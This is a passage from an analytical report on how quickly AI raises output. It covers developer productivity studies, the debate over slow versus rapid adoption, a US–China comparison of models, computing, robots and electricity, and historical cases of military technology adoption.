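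Output changed very little when the target was announced. It rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and kept rising as that person used it more, reaching twice its earlier level after about nine months. By comparing developers with their own earlier records and with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a 46 percent gain to AI. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant. These estimates are probably too low because they treat the company-wide surge in output in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

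As the number of pull requests doubled, the median one grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's older code seems to have been an obstacle to new technology, as the old steam plants were. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44 percent in codebases begun since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase might have been due to chance. The newer code also used more modern programming tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

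Reviewing became the bottleneck, with each reviewer handling about twice as many changes. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not undo changes more often than before, though that measure misses defects that take longer to appear. The company changed how it checked its work in less than a year, much faster than factory owners changed their layouts. But it was an unusually keen adopter, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

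Several steps remain between a pull request and a product that people use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these steps and compared each with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the increases they measured 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each type of tool.

| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
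|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases to users | 10% | 20% |

With autonomous agents added, the combined increase in commits reached 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases, because autonomous agents couldn't publish releases and the 30 percent leaves out any effect they had. Without them, commits rose by 140 percent, still far more than releases.

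Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort. If AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by *x*, and people there put in the same effort as before, the stage's own output grows by a factor *y*:

*y* = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula gives incoming work a weight of three quarters and human effort a weight of one quarter. The power of −3 comes from an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which is low and means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives 55 percent more files, and repeating the calculation through the remaining stages gives 9 percent more releases, close to the measured 10 percent.

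Under this formula, if AI wrote code infinitely fast, *x*⁻³ would be zero and the number of files would rise by 59 percent. Releases, the last stage, would rise by only 9.5 percent, hardly more than they already had with autocomplete. Faster code-writing alone can't increase releases much further, because people at the later stages have become the limit.

Demirer and colleagues fitted this simple model to the autocomplete results, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test. It underestimates the effect of agents, probably because agents also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on more of those stages. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan's summary of the research, that Demirer thinks firms are still using workflows from before AI and could move people from writing code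 to merging, releasing and maintaining it.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a developer might put twice as much into each one and the data exclude most of the software that firms write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps increased sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. People also have limited time for apps, however good the apps are.

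The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose with accumulated use, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models released in the same months. Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. If so, a follower country can get the same gains as soon as it has a comparable model. But firms that began early will stay ahead for a while, even after rivals get the same tools, if the gains come from practice. At the company He and colleagues studied, that lead would have been about nine months.

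### The argument that people set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the fullest case for slow adoption. Their median forecast is that AI will transform the economy over decades, because each stage between a new model and its wide use has its own speed limit. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity.

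Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption partly to safety. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old, largely because simple models are easier to test. A newer tool for detecting sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can learn everything it needs from existing text. Some knowledge comes only from trials on patients or changes to real organisations, and societies limit how quickly anyone may run such experiments.

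The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors had already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another survey, use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, so people can start using it without asking their institution to buy or install anything.

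This is a good answer to the claim that institutions can keep AI out, but a weaker one on the question of how much AI raises output. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes but still sees patients one at a time. A programmer who writes three times as much code still has to wait for someone to review it. The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a bad measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is true of a few powerful decisions, but most of an economy's output comes from ordinary work that people repeat every day.

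The AI Futures Project's better argument is that a few adopters matter more than the rest. In *AI 2027*, these are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and if AI research speeds up, the resulting systems might help with the other obstacles. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers, particularly where firms need robots or rebuilt factories, but doesn't think they will last long. A country could therefore gain an early military or research advantage from AI while its average firm had barely changed. An advantage in total output would come later, because it depends on the average firm adopting AI.

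The two sides also disagree about how fast a machine can learn from experience. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the danger of testing them on public roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may have come from how much data the software needed. If future systems learn from as little practice as people do, tests on real roads or in hospitals could be far shorter. Some tests, such as a drug trial that checks for side effects after five years, would still take years.

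*Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company builds superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated use in the outside world. Narayanan (2026) later said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He did not expect any single laboratory result to put everyone out of work suddenly.

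Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit how fast AI is adopted, but they look for ways to reduce the obstacles. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. The length of the delay is then partly a political choice, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might choose a shorter one.

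### Why fast AI progress hasn't yet shown up in output

AI capabilities have advanced faster than most people expected. In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared earlier forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

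Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions were close for most tests, though the median for one cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd blames much of his error on early forecasts that often fell halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and a return to the slower one before it. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to many separate ones.

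Revenue also beat the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total output or employment by now. The record so far doesn't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or Todd are right, because all three would expect this combination of fast progress and little economic change. Todd thinks AI might match human abilities by 2030 and that most of the economy will carry on as usual until quite late.

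AI companies' revenue is better evidence of use than a survey because it shows how much customers will pay. It is still small next to a national economy. Even if every customer were American, $100 billion in revenue would be about 0.3 percent of American output, which is around $30 trillion a year. The revenue figures are also annualised, meaning they are a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

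A payment to an AI company is usually a cost to the firm that makes it. If a bank spends a million dollars on AI and produces nothing extra, the AI company's revenue rises but the bank becomes less profitable. If the bank uses that AI to do work worth ten million, the AI company's revenue badly understates the benefit. National output also counts only the value each firm adds, so statisticians subtract what the bank paid for AI when calculating the bank's contribution.

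At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. An analyst who used Anthropic's sales to the company to estimate the growth in its software output would have greatly overestimated it.

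## The United States and China compared on models, adoption and factories

The rivalry between the United States and China is a test of how quickly better AI turns into national strength. America has better models and far more computing power, while China has a larger industrial base and a government plan to put AI to use across the economy. If better models quickly produce industrial strength, America should soon begin to pull away, but if wide use matters more, a country a few months behind could do at least as well. Some of the available figures are only days old, but others date from 2023 or earlier and may no longer be accurate.

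### The case for a second Great Divergence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers made a confident case for America. It asked whether AI might cause another Great Divergence, the historians' term for how industrialised countries pulled far ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution. The Council compared countries on AI investment, model performance and AI use, and found that the United States ranks first on most measures, with China second and the European Union third. The White House restated the argument in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the President's annual economic report.

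In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into AI companies in the United States and $9 billion into those in China. Chinese government spending, which the Council estimates at $56 billion for 2025, narrows the gap considerably, but spending by America's big technology firms on their own data centres widens it again.

It is much less clear how much this will add to output. The Council collected estimates of AI's effect on total output, most of them over about ten years, which range from about 1 percent to 45 percent. It thinks the lowest are already implausible, because AI-related investment alone raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. That is weak evidence, because the low estimates are of the lasting gain, while building a data centre adds to output during construction whether or not the centre ever makes anyone more productive.

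The Council also leaves out AGI, the case in which a short lead would matter most. It cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that growth would reach 45 percent a year if AI could do all human work, but it analyzes only AI that does part of that work. Its measures also leave out factories and robots, where China is strongest.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has another weakness. The first divergence was between countries that industrialised and those that did not, but China is adopting AI too. By the Council's own figures, middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income economies for less than 1 percent. If AI divides the world between adopters and non-adopters, China will probably be on the same side as the United States.

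In his April 2026 testimony to the House committee, Chan agreed that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI were all that mattered. But he said China is mostly competing to make cheaper models, adopt AI more widely and use it in physical machines.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model, one that customers can use only through its developer, first matched the score of the best model that anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. By December 3, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

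The size of the gap depends on the date used to measure it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Only one American model ranked above it that day on a second index from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose scores Raschka used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that, reaching about thirteen weeks in early December.

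An average over many releases is a steadier measure. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the leading downloadable model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older Chinese models and found a similar gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

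These comparisons may still understate how far behind the follower is. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests and reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions, some of which also end up in its training data. A company's own unusual problems are much like private test questions, so the longer lag may be closer to what the company would notice.

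The figures also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Keeping models private affects catch-up time because Chinese developers learn partly from American models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Chan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, though he thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. A follower can't easily distil a model that its owner uses only in-house, so if American companies began to keep their best systems to themselves, the real gap could grow while the public one stayed at three months.

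A lag measured in months also leaves out price, which may matter more to a firm deciding whether to use AI at all. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, found that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about a quarter of the price. That advantage seems to have shrunk. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in October and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which was slightly better than the Kimi model.

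### Computing power

The American lead is much larger in computing than in models. The Council of Economic Advisers puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 74 percent in May 2025, although the data behind that figure cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. American companies also spend more. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, while Luong uses an estimate of under $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate she cites puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, still less than a third of what the four American companies invested. According to Chan, those four planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

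The largest known training run in America in 2025 used about 33 times as much computing as the largest in China, by Luong's figures, yet this gave America a lead of only months. Chinese laboratories have had to get more from each chip, for example with "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. They have also had help from distillation, smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

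Efficiency helps less once a model is popular, because every user needs computing time. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 17, 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of capacity. Releasing the weights gets around this shortage, since other companies can run the model on their own chips. But many of those companies are outside China, along with the workers the model makes more productive.

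China is trying to make its own chips. Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Some of that change came from American export controls, which removed the competition, so the shift in market share overstates how much Chinese chips have improved. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000.

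China's main obstacle is making advanced chips in volume. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and export controls prevent Chinese plants from buying them. With older machines, the plants have to print a layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan reports that Chinese producers aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Chan concludes that the controls slow China's AI now and may speed up its chip industry later.

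### The diffusion deficit

Ding argued in 2023 that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, and called the difference a "diffusion deficit". He divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries, into those that reflect the ability to produce new technology and those that reflect the ability to spread it. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators.

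He thinks observers overrate China as they once overrated the Soviet Union, by counting scientists and research spending and paying less attention to ordinary factories. The comparison is limited because Soviet firms had almost no competitors and few foreign customers. Chinese manufacturers have to compete abroad with the best in the world, which gives them a strong reason to adopt whatever lowers their costs.

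Ding found a similar pattern in AI skills. He counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. China does better on elite talent. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at one top conference in 2022. All these numbers are several years old, and none measures the supply of ordinary engineers and technicians, who matter most in Ding's theory.

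Newer evidence on whether the deficit has closed is mixed. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which companies in Greater China and North America were level in commercial use of AI. But the study of Python code described earlier found that AI wrote a clearly higher share of the code in the United States than in China at the end of 2024. That study may understate Chinese use, and programming is in any case an American strength.

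Every such comparison depends heavily on the question. The Council of Economic Advisers gives several measures of business use, all of them American except the last, which comes from a global survey by McKinsey:

| What the survey or data counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% | September 2025 |
| Workers using generative AI at work | About 40% | 2025 |
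| Businesses paying for an AI subscription | 45% | Around the end of 2025 |
| Organisations worldwide using AI | 78% | 2024 |

The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a broad sample of firms about production. The subscription figure comes from Ramp, which sells payment cards to businesses and whose customers are probably keener on new technology than the average firm. The same country could appear far behind America or well ahead of it, depending on which row is used.

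CSIS adds that a growing number of American companies run on Chinese open-weight models, so some of America's success at adoption rests on Chinese work. The American gain is still real, since a firm that answers customers more cheaply benefits wherever the model came from. But this reliance on Chinese models weakens the idea that a country needs the best models of its own to adopt AI widely.

### AI Plus

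China's government centred its AI policy on adoption in August 2025, when the State Council, its cabinet, issued the AI Plus initiative. The plan calls for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Its targets are 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) from CNAS, another Washington research institute.

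These targets are less demanding than they appear. The State Council set the percentages for the spread of AI agents and "intelligent terminals", which can include phones and cars with AI features. Organisations worldwide had already passed 70 percent in 2024 by the loosest measure in the table, but American firms would have to increase their use sevenfold to reach 70 percent by the strictest. China could meet its target on time without much change in how its factories or offices work.

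Luong describes substantial support for the plan, including subsidies for companies that use existing models and offers from provinces to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half. Firms may also record the data they hold as an asset on their balance sheets. She leaves open whether China prefers this approach or was forced into it by the chip shortage.

Luong argues that the strategy could produce an advantage that better American models would not remove. Cheap open models make it easier for factories, warehouses and robot makers to use AI. Their machines then generate data about physical work, which can't be collected from the internet, and developers use it to build better models for the next machines. American export controls restrict the chips needed to train the largest models, but they do little to stop a factory in Shenzhen from recording how its robots handle parts.

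It is plausible that data from factories and streets gives China an advantage, but China should then have the best software for controlling machines by now, and it does not. Its advantage so far is in making the machines. Chan says people in the industry widely regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in autonomous driving, and that American firms also have some of the best robotics models.

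Job losses are likely to be the most serious political limit on AI Plus. CNAS describes how a Beijing company replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system. In 2025 a court ruled that this was not a valid reason to dismiss him, and that the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or move him to other work. Beijing's labour bureau then published the ruling as a model case to guide other courts in similar disputes.

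Companies can still use AI under the ruling, but they save less by doing so. If a firm automates the work of twenty clerks and has to keep all of them, it pays for the software on top of their wages and gains only if the clerks do other useful work. American employers can usually dismiss staff much more easily, so the same system might pay for itself sooner in the United States. Beijing can order state-owned firms to keep their workers as well as to adopt AI, and CNAS expects its push for adoption to conflict increasingly with its wish for stable employment and its fear of collective protest.

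Official targets have also long given Chinese officials a reason to inflate their reports. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that local governments there had falsified economic data for years. Adoption is easier to exaggerate than tax revenue, because a factory that installs a chatbot for its front office can count as an adopter. An announcement in 2027 that China has passed 70 percent adoption would therefore be poor evidence by itself. Electricity use in data centres, sales of industrial software and output per worker would be harder to fake.

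Weak demand for software may slow adoption too. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for it than customers elsewhere, which is partly why the government subsidises access. Low prices help a product spread quickly but leave its developers with less money for chips.

### Factories, robots and electricity

China produces close to 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States around 17 percent, according to World Bank figures for 2023. The gap in robot installations is wider. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total and 20 percent more than the year before. American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots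 installed in China, so the country could expand its stock considerably without foreign suppliers.

China has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, which ranks eighth worldwide, according to figures the International Federation of Robotics gave in June 2026. China had 166 for every 10,000 workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea. The Federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) put China's total at about 2 million robots, which implies a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million. The Federation's earlier figure for China, 470 per 10,000 workers in 2023, was well above America's. Since the number of robots has kept rising, the drop must come from counting workers more broadly.

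The number of robots per worker shows how far the average factory has automated, and by that measure China still has the diffusion deficit Ding describes. Annual installations show how quickly a country can make machines and put them to work, which matters more if AI creates a sudden demand for them. Neither figure measures AI use, because most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat a fixed program. Better AI might let them handle varied work, and China would then have about 2 million machines to upgrade or replace.

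Humanoid robots depend more directly on AI, since they are meant to do many jobs in places built for people. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 in 2025, and thinks American firms may struggle to match Chinese production. China already makes huge numbers of the batteries, motors and sensors humanoids need, for use in electric cars and phones. But 5,000 humanoids are a very small addition to a workforce of 120 million, and many early buyers want them for research or demonstrations. The figure shows that China can manufacture humanoids, but it is little evidence that they do useful work.

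Electricity is the other large Chinese advantage. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that over the past four years it added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. The United States added almost 50 gigawatts in 2024, according to its Energy Information Administration. About 80 percent of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. Even at 15 percent of their maximum, those plants would generate around 570 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 426 that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

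American companies can get chips but increasingly struggle to find power for them, while Chinese companies have power but too few good chips. The American power shortage comes partly from slow permits and queues to connect to the grid, which a government could shorten fairly quickly, and partly from a lack of transformers, which would take longer to fix. China is short of good chips because it lacks chipmaking machines that it doesn't yet know how to make commercially.

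### Which country leads at each step

| Step | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public models, late 2026 | Has the best models | About 3 months behind overall (Raschka), 6 to 7 in cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | United States |
| Spending on data centres, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Estimates run from under $40 billion to $98 billion (Luong) | United States |
| Business use of AI | Level with China in one survey | Level with North America in the same survey (CSIS) | Unclear |
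| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | Around 17% | Close to 30% | China |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 (International Federation of Robotics) | China |
| New generating capacity | Almost 50 gigawatts in 2024 | Over 540 gigawatts in 2025 (Chan) | China |

The United States leads in AI models and computing, and China leads in factories and electric power. It is still unclear which country leads in adoption. The American lead in models is the easiest to lose, because China has been closing gaps of that size within months. The lead in computing should last longer, since a rival needs years to build chip plants and the machines that equip them. China's lead in factories and power also took many years to build, and American firms could not match it as quickly as Moonshot can match an American model.

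Which of these leads matters more depends on what a country wants from AI. Software, scientific research and cyber operations need models, chips and skilled people, and the United States is ahead at nearly every step for which there is good evidence. Making goods and robots in large numbers also requires factories, parts and electricity. A Chinese firm with a three-month-old model could well be mass-producing them while an American firm with the latest model is still building its plant.

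## How armed forces have turned new technology into advantage

Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. They have to decide what it is for, buy it, train people to use it and rewrite their plans around it, without the competition that pushes firms to adopt whatever works. Because major wars are rare, a navy or air force may not learn for decades whether it chose well.

### Electricity and war

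*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies economists' work on general-purpose technologies to armed forces. Most research on military innovation looks at single weapons, such as the aircraft carrier. Electricity, by contrast, had uses almost everywhere in armed forces, from searchlights and field telephones to the motors that handled a ship's guns. Ding and Dafoe argue that its military effect came from the sum of many such improvements and took decades to arrive. Part of the effect was indirect, because electrified factories could make more weapons.

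Few people foresaw how electricity would change warfare. Magazines of the 1890s and 1900s predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the navy, made the opposite mistake. He wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but within ten years ships could hardly operate without it. Ding and Dafoe take this history as a reason to distrust forecasts about AI weapons. Fiske's error may also be a reason to be equally cautious about forecasts that AI will change little.

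Electricity's largest military effect may have been indirect, through its use in factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with driving this surge, though the government's willingness to buy every aircraft it could get must also have contributed a great deal. They also cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

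The evidence on delay is more mixed. The table uses dates from Ding and Dafoe, who include the submarine as an example of a technology with few other uses.

| Technology | First in service | In wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | About 20 years |
| Electric gun firing in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914 (half the battle fleet) | Over 40 years |
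| Submarines in the leading navies | 1900 | 1913 | 13 years |

Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity's slow spread with the quick arrival of the submarine, but the difference between naval radio and the submarine is only a year. The longest delay in the table also combines two inventions: firing a single gun by electricity, and the much harder task of firing all of a ship's heavy guns from one central position, which half the British battle fleet could do in 1914. Radio's slow spread from ships to aircraft is better evidence for their view. The first aircraft sets worked very badly, and twenty years passed before an air force equipped all its planes.

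The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it part of its operations, partly because senior officers saw that it would let people on land give them orders. Until then, captains had been masters of their ships once they left port.

Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that newer technologies may spread faster. The estimate also depends heavily on which delay one uses. The delay for British naval radio was fourteen years, which would end in 2032 if counted from 2018, when the US military was developing its first large image-recognition project.

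### Why Russia fell behind Britain

Ding and Dafoe also argue that the armed forces that gain most from a new technology are those with a strong civilian industry in it. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's military took electricity seriously. It trained scientists, tried out equipment and bought more electrical goods than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them, and in 1904 Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat.

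Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off those imports, its factories could not replace them. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

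Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so its failure might have had nothing to do with electricity in particular. Ding and Dafoe check this by looking at submarines. Russia had eighteen before the war, some as good as any foreign design, which suggests that its navy could master a new technology when it needed only a small group of specialists. The check is useful but imperfect, because Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' diesel-electric engines and ran short of those too.

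In AI, this argument favours the country with more engineers who can adapt models to particular military jobs, provided its military can draw on them. In a working paper, Ding measured how much each country's civilian and military sectors share research, technology, facilities and investment, and found China well behind the United States. Many American officials believe China is better at combining the two sectors. If Ding is right, China's larger factories and workforce may help its armed forces less than their size suggests.

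American firms also face obstacles to working with the military. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI companies. They generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer, but its contract law and buying procedures were among the most serious obstacles. Companies wanted quick awards and room to revise a product as they learned, while traditional defence contracts fix the requirements at the start. The department already had legal authority to use more flexible agreements, so officials could shorten contracting delays without any new technology.

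### Money and reorganisation

A military with strong industry behind it may still misunderstand how to use a new technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It had the world's best battleships, and its admirals had made their careers in them, so they saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that could spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out that carriers could strike on their own.

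In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses this case to explain his theory of "adoption capacity". Whether a country adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. The organisational change is greater if the innovation alters what a service sees as its main task or threatens its leaders. Money alone is often not enough. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers and failed, because launching and recovering aircraft at sea, in step with the rest of a fleet, is extremely hard to learn.

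The expense of an innovation and the disruption it causes can favour different countries. FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains, in its account of Horowitz's earlier book, that expensive innovations can help states that are already rich and powerful. A cheap but disruptive innovation may instead help a newcomer with fewer traditions to defend. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly, and had an advantage until the others reorganised too.

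Horowitz expected AI to meet the same resistance wherever it threatened a high-status job. He thought Project Maven, the American programme to analyse drone video automatically, would be fairly easy to adopt because no powerful group of officers had built careers on watching it. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, competed more directly with pilots, and the military did not fund its production. Cost and technical doubts can also end a programme, so the X-47B case is suggestive evidence at best.

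He was less sure whether AI would help leaders or followers. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, he expected it to spread quickly and narrow the gap between countries. If the most useful systems come from secret military research or need very expensive computing, he expected the leaders to keep their advantage longer. Ding and Dafoe doubt that commercial technology narrows gaps so easily, because buying an electric generator was not enough to electrify an army.

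Both could be right about different steps. Chinese developers have matched American models within months, as Horowitz's first scenario would suggest. But a military that downloads a good model still has to connect it to its sensors and weapons, train people to rely on it to the right degree, and perhaps give up a way of fighting it values. AI engineers could do much of the technical work, but better software does not settle whether an air force run by fighter pilots will buy fewer fighters, because that depends on who has the authority to decide.

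### Why stolen designs are not enough

A rival can also try to catch up by copying weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become much more complex. It compares Germany's attempt to match British battleships between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. China had far better access to foreign knowledge, through trade, foreign investment and computer espionage, so it should have found copying easier if access mattered most.

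The interview in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, explains why modern fighters are hard to copy. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is tacit, meaning that people learned it from experience and never fully wrote it down, and it is divided among thousands of them. A stolen blueprint may be out of date, and may not record how a factory makes a certain alloy or how engineers got two parts to work together. An impurity in a turbine blade or a slight error in the width of a cooling hole can destroy an engine. A part that works perfectly on its own may corrode because of the metal next to it.

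As of 2019, China had been working on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Political scientists had objected that a determined country would find a way to catch up. Mauro Gilli replied that determination does not replace years of practice, and that the examples people usually cite, such as Imperial Germany, come from a time when weapons were simpler.

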